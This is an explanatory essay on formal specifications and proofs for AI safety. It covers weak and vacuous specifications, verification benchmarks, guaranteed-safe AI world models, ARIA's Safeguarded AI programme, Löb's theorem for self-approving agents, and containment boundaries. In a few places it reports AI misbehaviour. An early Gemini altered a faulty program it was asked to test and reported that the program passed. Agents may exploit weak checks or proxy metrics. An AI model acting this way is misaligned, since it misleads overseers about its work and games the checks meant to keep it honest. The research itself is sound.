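If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. If it also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program that returns a list of zeros can satisfy it. The specification must also require every value to occur equally often in the input and the output. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives a real example of an incomplete specification, one for convolution (a way of combining two lists of numbers) that fixes only the length of the result.

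Contradictory assumptions are worse, because everything follows from them. Suppose the author of the refund agent's approval method types = instead of ≤ and assumes R + P = L. Together with the agent's check, this gives

R + P = L, a > 0, R + P + a ≤ L ⊢ φ.

No numbers satisfy all three assumptions, so the sequent is valid for every φ, and the verifier accepts even a method that adds a million to P. Verifying a caller would expose the mistake, because nobody could prove that the assumptions hold at the call, but an unverified web server can still call the method. Language models seem to make this mistake rarely. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which concerns a verifier for programs that manage their own memory, found that only a small fraction of the specifications written by language models were logically inconsistent.

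A specification can also be too strong. An author who wants a program to reject every negative number might write ∀x (negative(x) ∧ rejected(x)) instead of ∀x (negative(x) → rejected(x)). No program can satisfy the first formula, because it requires every number to be negative. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found "and" in place of "if … then" in 15 human-written specifications for one benchmark. An impossible requirement at least blocks the proof, unlike a missing requirement, which makes the proof easier.

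### From English to logic

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They cite *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, were semantically correct. A language model received an English description of a problem, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and a file defining the possible actions. It had to write the starting state and the goal in PDDL.

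Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2. The lower figure is GPT-4o's score without special training, and the higher one is the largest Gemma model's score after training on the task. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, but most of them did not match the problems described. To detect this, Zuo and colleagues turned each problem into a graph of objects and facts, added any goal facts that had to be true anyway, and checked whether the graph matched the correct one apart from the names of objects. Many errors were mundane. For example, the models repeatedly declared object types in domains that have none, presumably because they had seen other versions of the same domains.

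Newer models have nearly solved this task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 Planetarium problems per setting and allowed up to three attempts with feedback:

| Model | Correct without a worked example | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

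The feedback helped the two stronger models only a little, since their first attempts were already 93% to 98% correct. On problems that involve time and quantities, their output matched the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases. That measure is stricter, since a file can differ from the reference and still match the description. The descriptions also followed the structure of the PDDL closely, which real requests seldom do.

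*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used less tidy language. Employees of a video game testing company, most of whom did not know PDDL, wrote 90 goals, half of which could not be expressed with the available predicates. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Across all six, models wrote a formula for a goal that couldn't be expressed 18 times and wrongly gave up 9 times. The first error is more dangerous for a safety rule, because the rule's author receives a valid formula that means something else.

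### Specification, code and proof together

Translating a goal is only one part of producing verified software. In 2025, several benchmarks began to test the whole task. *VERINA* (2025) tests code, specification and proof separately in Lean, and *VerifyThisBench* (2025) requires all three from an English description.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each one, an AI system first writes a specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the hidden specification. The best systems in the original study completed 1 of the 161 problems.

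Sosso and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which had more time and better tools. The best agent completed 59 problems. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark, where 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were wrong. The benchmark's developers reviewed each of these findings and accepted them all. When the agents could use their own specifications instead, Claude wrote a valid specification of the English description and proved its program against it for 151 of the 157 feasible problems. The agent itself judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning.

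*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working specifications and proof hints for 98.2% of 110 existing Dafny programs, in two attempts on average.

Results are much lower for contest problems in Verus. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites end-to-end rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's own system, which divides the work among seven agents based on Opus 4.7, reached 7.8% with a larger budget. It produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed hidden tests, but only 535 of these also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. The system therefore often wrote a correct program without an adequate specification.

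### How often a proof succeeds against a weak specification

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods, 3,323 had weak specifications. This rate partly reflects the larger source dataset, whose builders asked a language model for one weak and one strong specification per problem. But in files with a single method, even 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak by the paper's definition. The rate among all attempts may be lower, because the sample contains only verified methods and weak specifications are easier to verify. In a smaller dataset labelled by hand, 51 of 218 specifications were weak, and the reviewers had marked 19 of those as strong.

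One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with a longest possible step of 1, the original code returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Weakness in this sense is a fault when the task has one right answer, as in the ladder problem. It is acceptable in the refund rules, which leave the amount open by design, as any control envelope does.

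Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reran an earlier system for writing verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs on a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that they return the right answer. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, which probably explains the pattern.

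In Vempaty and colleagues' system, the postcondition of every verified component refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

Attempting a proof doesn't reliably reveal a bad specification. In the CLEVER audit, 81 entries had a flawed specification or supporting definition, and Claude still proved programs correct against 34 of them.

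### Checks on a specification

Since no check is complete, developers need several that fail in different ways.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity test | Contradictory assumptions, conditions that never occur | Missing requirements |
| Mutation | Requirements missing from the specification | Gaps that no mutation happens to hit |
| Examples shown to users | Misread intentions | Cases outside the examples, users' mistakes |
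| Proved consequences | Conflicts with what the author expects | Expectations that nobody states |
| Double formalisation | One author's slips and assumptions | Errors that both authors make |

A vacuity test is an attempt to prove something that should be false. Silva and colleagues add "assert false" to the end of a test program. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other. If the proof fails, there may still be a contradiction that Dafny did not find. For the misnamed refund event, the corresponding test is whether □¬refund_issued holds in every log. If it does, the rule has never applied.

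The sorting specification that requires only order passes the vacuity test, but mutation shows that it is too weak. A tool changes the program, for example by swapping two elements or replacing the whole body with "return the empty list", and runs the verifier again. Some changes make no difference to what a program does, so if a changed program still verifies, the tool looks for an input on which it and the original give different outputs. Silva and colleagues' tool automatically found such an input for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications.

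A tool can also mutate the specification and check whether the program still verifies. If it strengthens R ≤ L to R + P ≤ L and the refund agent still verifies, the shop's owner has to decide whether the limit was meant to cover approved money as well. Silva and colleagues mention IronSpec, a tool for testing specifications, which found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

Lahiri describes a way to test a specification without a program, by checking that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects altered ones. For the input 3, 1, 2, the order-only specification accepts the correct output 1, 2, 3, but also the altered output 1, 1, 2. This approach found a fault that expert reviewers had missed. They had labelled a specification of the elements common to two lists as strong, although it required only that the result have no repeats and that every element in it occur in both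 lists. An empty result always meets those requirements. The specification can be repaired by requiring that an element be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists.

Users can also judge examples. Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and has the user choose the right outputs. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. With the same method, the shop's owner would see the trace confirm(17), refund(17), refund(17) and decide whether to allow it.

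An author can also state something that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove it. Sorting an already sorted list should return the same list, but this doesn't follow from order alone. Silva and colleagues automate one such consequence, that the output is unique. With Q(x, y) for "the specification allows output y for input x", the formula is

Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂.

A test program calls the method twice with the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only a method's specification when it reasons about a call, so the proof does not check the code inside the method. A specification that mistakenly requires descending order would pass, because it still allows only one output for each input, even though that output is wrong.

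In double formalisation, two people or models write the specification independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. CLEVER's scoring works like this, and it exposed most of the flawed specifications. For 13 problems, though, the two versions followed different but defensible readings of the English. When Claude wrote up to four readings for each of 105 unmatched problems, a reading matched the hidden specification on only 11 of them. Two versions can also agree because they share a mistake. If no program can meet either version, they count as equivalent under CLEVER's definition, which requires only that exactly the same programs satisfy both. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each version.

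Asking a language model whether the formula matches the English takes less effort but is less reliable. Rosa and colleagues found that their model's verdicts matched a manual audit in only 13 of 24 cases. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark for Verus, running specifications on concrete cases caught errors that language-model judges missed.

### The case for intent formalization

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a program can check. Lahiri argues that AI systems write code faster than people can review it, and that mistakes in that code are hard to spot because it looks right. A specification would give people something shorter to examine, and a machine could then check the code against it.

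A developer can begin with a few tests where the request is ambiguous, add conditions that the program checks as it runs, and use a verifier only for the parts that matter most. Developers can go furthest with special-purpose languages, in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the code. One such system turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified parsers. Language models have also written postconditions that caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

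Much of this evidence comes from Lahiri's own group and from small, self-contained problems. Lahiri lists what is still missing, including specifications for concurrent software and a way to specify changes. A request such as "add caching" also implies that everything else should stay the same, and somebody has to specify what that includes.

The case depends on specifications being easier to check than code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), arguing that the specifications of many real programs are too complex and change too often for verification to be worthwhile. Whether a specification is easier to check than the code depends on the program. The refund limit fits on one line, whereas a microkernel has no short specification. People will need automatic checks even where the formulas are short, since expert reviewers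 misjudged a two-line specification of common elements.

### Proofs that mislead

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel dispute the idea that formal proof removes carelessness from AI-written work. They are most concerned when developers train an AI system by rewarding proofs, because the system may learn to exploit any weakness in the checking.

Some examples concern what a proof or test covers. A proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's meaning may assume that the program terminates, which can make the result useless. An early version of Gemini, asked to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected it and then reported that the program had passed.

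Provers can also accept false statements. ACL2, an established proof assistant, lets users add code whose soundness they vouch for themselves, and such code can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had recorded 83 ways to prove a falsehood, 9 of which were still open.

One reader replied that Lean is vulnerable to manipulation through lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, since its kernel has no known holes. A later comment mentioned a new checker for Lean proofs that is meant to withstand deliberate attacks. Another reader suggested writing software in Lean from the start, which would avoid translation errors and leave only the compiler to be trusted. A response to this was that most people who program with AI will stay with Python and TypeScript, because language models handle them best and they have the most libraries.

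A better proof checker rejects more invalid proofs, but it still accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Dougherty and von Hippel therefore work on getting specifications from people and validating them, as well as on hardening provers. The reader who defended Lean writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are at least accidental. But accidental errors are common enough; people wrote all 80 of the flawed specifications in CLEVER.

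## From a proof to a claim that an AI system is safe

A valid proof from a well-chosen specification is still a proof about a model. Someone who asks whether an AI system is safe wants to know what it will do to people, bank accounts and power grids. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that proofs can support an answer if the model also describes the system's surroundings. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

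- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. ("Safety" has its everyday meaning here and isn't limited to safety properties.)
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the formal definition, a policy π picks the system's actions, and a world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what can happen after each action. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of a disaster. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the refund agent, ψ could be the probability that R ever exceeds L. The invariant proof shows that this probability is 0.

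Getting from this guarantee to a claim about the world takes four premises:

1. The specification excludes the harms that matter.
2. The world model covers everything that can happen, or bounds the probability of what it leaves out.
3. The proof is correct.
4. The deployed system is the one that the proof is about.

If all four premises are true, the system either can't cause those harms or causes them with at most the stated probability. Critics have attacked every premise, but mostly the one about the world model.

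### Harms, proofs and deployed systems

A specification writer who makes no translation errors may still be unable to define harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm can fail once a system optimises for it. If a shop measures harm by counting complaints, an agent can score well by making it hard to complain.

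The premise is more plausible for particular harms. "The car never hits anything" can be formalised for a whole car, even though nobody can write a formula for "the camera software recognises pedestrians". A DNA synthesiser could likewise have a specification that forbids it from making listed pathogens, though such specifications don't cover any harm they don't list.

A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so the third premise is the easiest to establish once a proof exists. But as Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, finding a proof for a whole language model is infeasible. One response is to verify the network's output, such as a program or a plan, instead of the network itself. Another is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers,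 then proving in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

Verification also has a limit that no computer can overcome. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argues that no finite verifier can certify every acceptable behaviour of arbitrarily high complexity. This rules out a universal verifier, but developers don't need one. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had already answered a similar objection based on the halting problem by pointing out that engineers can design their systems so that a proof is possible.

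The fourth premise depends on the trusted base, including the hardware. In the 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson notes that engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But according to an analysis he cites, software and programming failures account for only about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission.

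### How much of the world a model can cover

Suppose that in the refund agent's world model, each payment request moves money once, but the bank's software actually repeats a transfer whenever the first reply is slow. The proof that R never exceeds L is still valid in the model, but more than L can leave the shop's account. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in an assumption.

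Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
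| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction allows everything the detailed system can do, so level 4 amounts to a refinement proof in which physics is the concrete system. One design can combine several levels. The refund proof is at level 5 with respect to customers, since it holds whatever they write. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend modelling people's behaviour in general as a set of possibilities, without predicting which will occur. But a wide set makes many useful claims unprovable. For example, if customers may do anything, nobody can prove that they will understand the agent's messages.

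Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, one would have to simulate the body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and mapping about a millionth of one brain produced 1.4 petabytes. A commenter on the post replied that the proposals address a narrower question. Proving that a synthesiser can't make certain pathogens requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences, but no model of the body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but it doesn't help with a harmful sequence that nobody has listed.

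In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits. Another commenter objected that these models are based on measurements at each scale rather than derived from the scale below, and that nobody given only quantum field theory could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. If the objection is right, level 4 is unattainable for most systems, and a guarantee has to rely on models that experts have audited and tested.

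Proving that a program does no harm elsewhere is harder than proving that it does its own job. One commenter gives the example of an old database server on the internet with an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests can trigger. To prove that an agent never triggers the bug, the world model would have to include both the server and the bug. Omohundro focuses instead on protecting infrastructure. If the server's developers prove that it withstands any sequence of requests, nobody has to prove anything about the agent that sends them.

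Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If, at each of n steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 99% over 100 steps but 37% over 10,000. Someone also has to justify ε. Data from normal operation may not be enough, because an AI system that searches for plans that look safe in the model will tend to find the places where the model omits a danger.

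They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself be able to predict the world. But a plan can succeed even if the system doesn't predict its side effects, and a safety proof has to bound those side effects. A system's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can audit.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather put the effort into listing specific threats and examining each one. Making assumptions explicit does help outsiders challenge them, but the guarantee is still no more certain than the least certain assumption.

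AI systems can now write world models, which makes auditing those models more urgent. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models that language models wrote for games and open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the automated checks but only 28 matched the reference exactly, so the checks caught almost none of the differences. The language models tended to invent structure in games and to leave out expected structure in open-ended situations. A missing stakeholder or an invented option changes which outcomes count as reachable, and a correct planner can't make up for that. The benchmark is small, however, and a world model can differ from the reference without being dangerous.

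Accurate predictions aren't enough either. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), points out that errors can also enter through sensors, memory, the way the system scores plans, or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one together, with a measured error between them that a proof could account for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to construct.

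Because any world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want a program to compare the model's predictions with what happens. This comparison can raise too many alarms, as it did for the highway simulator. If the two disagree, a trustworthy backup takes over, since switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. The developer can also limit how long each approval lasts, so that the proof covers a shorter period.

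### The language that ARIA wants

None of the logics described so far can express all of this at once. Differential dynamic logic combines programs with continuous motion but has no probabilities, and PCTL has probabilities but no differential equations. In April 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited researchers to develop a language that has both. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Ideally, a single framework would cover differential equations, random processes, ordinary programs and neural networks with around 100 million parameters. It would also let engineers join separate models into larger ones, and a small change to a model would require only a small change to its proof.

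The language must also distinguish a known probability from uncertainty about what the probability is. A single number can describe a payment that fails 2% of the time, but it can't show that nobody knows whether the rate is 1% or 3%. The call therefore proposes describing a system by a class of probabilistic models. A system is correct if the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit in every model of the class.

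Specifications would be claims about probabilities at different times, for example that the probability of an overloaded power line an hour from now is at most half of what it is now. The programme's current thesis, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds the option of bounding harm relative to doing nothing. For a class M of models and a limit δ, one way to write this is:

```
for every m in M:
P_m(harm if the AI acts) − P_m(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ
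```

Suppose an AI system adjusts a power grid, and M contains one model of a mild winter and one of a severe winter:

| Winter | Blackout risk if the AI acts | If it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 points |
| Severe | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 points |

The system passes if δ is 0.25 percentage points. Under an absolute limit of 2%, it would fail because of a severe winter it didn't cause. But the designer has to define "doing nothing", because if the AI system already runs the grid, doing nothing could cause the blackout.

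The last part of the language is a format for proof certificates. One kind, called a supermartingale, bounds the probability that a random process ever goes wrong. Suppose a shop has a cash reserve of k thousand euros. Each day the reserve rises by one thousand with probability p and otherwise falls by one thousand. Nobody knows p exactly, but it is at least 2/3. The certificate is the function V(k) = 1/2ᵏ. Its average value on the next day is

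V(k) · (p/2 + 2(1 − p)) = V(k) · (2 − 1.5p),

which is never more than V(k) when p ≥ 2/3. At k = 0, when the shop is bankrupt, V is 1. A quantity that never rises on average can reach 1 with probability at most its starting value. So a shop that starts with ten thousand euros has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever going bankrupt, whatever the true p is. Checking V takes one line of algebra. For complicated systems, V can itself be a neural network, although checking it then takes much more work.

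ARIA planned to combine the results into a single, dissertation-length definition of the language during a second funding phase, due to end in September 2026. In August 2026, the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still described this definition as an intended output. It listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. In one of the application projects, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

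### From a gatekeeper to verified infrastructure

The original programme aimed much higher than supply chains. Its main component was a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI take an action only if there was a proof that the action was safe enough. In the most ambitious version of the programme, the world model would cover every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use that model to stop other AI systems, and one another, from taking actions that were too risky.

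ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to train AI systems for this work, but cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for those models to use. The programme also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, according to Ammann's thesis of May 2026. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

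Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The world-model premise is far easier to satisfy for a firewall than for a gatekeeper, because a firewall deals with data packets and its proof can cover every packet an attacker might send. The proof would not cover attacks that don't pass through the firewall. The change leaves the hardest part of the 2024 argument untested, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper is impossible, because ARIA made it for reasons of speed and politics.

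The new plan also relies on AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving. Checking the proofs reduces the need to trust these systems but does not remove it. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most capable models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Löb's theorem

If an AI system rewrites itself, the proof may no longer cover the deployed system. A natural remedy is to let the system make only changes it can prove safe. If "safe" means that the new version will also act only on proofs, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this remedy.

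Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let Prov(p) be the formula "T has a proof of p". By Löb's theorem, if T proves Prov(p) → p, then T proves p. T can therefore prove "if T has a proof of p, then p is true" only for statements it proves anyway.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to its own provability. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Every line below is a theorem of T:

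```
1. S ↔ (Prov(S) → p)                       construction of S
2. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S) → p)             from 1
3. Prov(S) → (Prov(Prov(S)) → Prov(p))     from 2, since T can combine proofs
4. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S))                 T can verify that a proof is a proof
5. Prov(S) → Prov(p)                       from 3 and 4
6. Prov(S) → p                             from 5 and the assumption Prov(p) → p
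7. S                                       from 1 and 6
8. Prov(S)                                 because T has now proved S
9. p                                       from 6 and 8
```

Now suppose that agent A₀ takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor, A₁, that follows the same rule. By inspecting A₁'s code, A₀ can prove that if A₁ takes action b, then Prov(safe(b)). To conclude that b is safe, A₀ also needs

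Prov(safe(b)) → safe(b)

for every action b that A₁ might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if it already proves safe(b). If T proved it for every b, T would prove that every action is safe, including any action that it also proves unsafe, and so would be inconsistent. A₀ could approve A₁ only by working out in advance that each of A₁'s possible actions is safe, which removes most of the benefit of a faster successor.

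The difficulty arises because A₀ may rely only on what it can prove in T. The theorem doesn't suggest that A₁'s proofs are wrong. T may be sound, and people trust ordinary arithmetic without a proof of its soundness. The difficulty remains for agents with limited computing power, since Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length.

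### Agents that approve their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called agents that approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, after the repeating pattern of floor tiles. The simplest way round Löb's theorem is a series of theories. T₁ contains T₀ and the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. But each generation has a weaker theory than the one before, and after ten generations the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor.

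Two of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions work for any number of generations of agents. One is an infinite descending series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. The other lets every generation use the same theory by adding a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom fixes. An agent accepts its successor's theorems after replacing κ with κ − 1. They regarded both constructions as technical workarounds that solved only part of the problem, and they had no satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities.

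Probabilities may make the problem easier, because Löb's theorem concerns proof and doesn't apply directly to degrees of belief. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent chooses a policy, which fixes its response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the self-modifying policy can't score higher, so the agent never strictly prefers it.

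Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses every future action at once and never has to trust a later version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. A version of the result in which the agent makes one choice at a time comes closer, but it assumes that the choices never work against each other. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, including any harmful goals.

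Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences like S, and offers two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimates that later arguments can overturn, and suggests that a system making such estimates could plausibly trust itself. Neither paper gives developers a way to certify a self-modifying system today.

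### A checker that the agent can't change

The problem is far smaller if the successor only proves theorems and never acts. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver suggests limiting it to the role of a theorem-proving assistant. The assistant gives the first agent its proof that an action is safe. By checking the proof line by line, the first agent obtains its own proof of safe(b), without having to assume that whatever the assistant proves is true. Weaver adds that in a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean restricting which parts it may change.

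The refund agent already has this structure. The shop can replace the language model, or let it retrain itself every night, and the proof that R never exceeds L still holds, as long as the model can't change or bypass the limit check. *Containment Verification* (2026) generalises the idea to a verified boundary around an agent. The guarantee requires every external effect to pass through the boundary, so the developer has to add a sandbox that blocks other routes. The guarantee doesn't cover hardware, timing, or whether the agent deceives or manipulates people.

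A fixed checker also has to change sometimes, for instance when the shop wants a new rule. T can prove that a new checker accepts only valid proofs in T, since that is an ordinary claim about a program. But by Löb's theorem, T can't prove that every statement with a valid proof in T is true. People have to accept that without a proof in T, as they do the specification.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

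Even with a guarantee that the probability of disaster is below one in a million, someone has to decide whether that is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits, as it does for other dangerous technologies, ideally through collective deliberation. A limit can be a curve that gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Developers would have to show that they stay below it, and regulators could challenge their assumptions. Tegmark would make this a legal duty and ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them.

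ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to connect specifications with what society values. Ammann describes two kinds of method. In one, different groups deliberate about risks and specifications. In the other, a bargaining formula combines the groups' preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known.

A well-known formula, due to John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. Suppose a grid operator and the local residents negotiate how much extra blackout risk an AI controller may cause:

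| Limit on extra risk | Operator's gain | Residents' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The formula gives 1 in 1,000. That result depends on who takes part and on what happens if they reach no agreement. People in the next town who share the grid have no say unless somebody includes them. Ammann treats as open problems both the legitimacy of such choices and how a regulator who didn't produce a proof can tell that it concerns the system actually in use.
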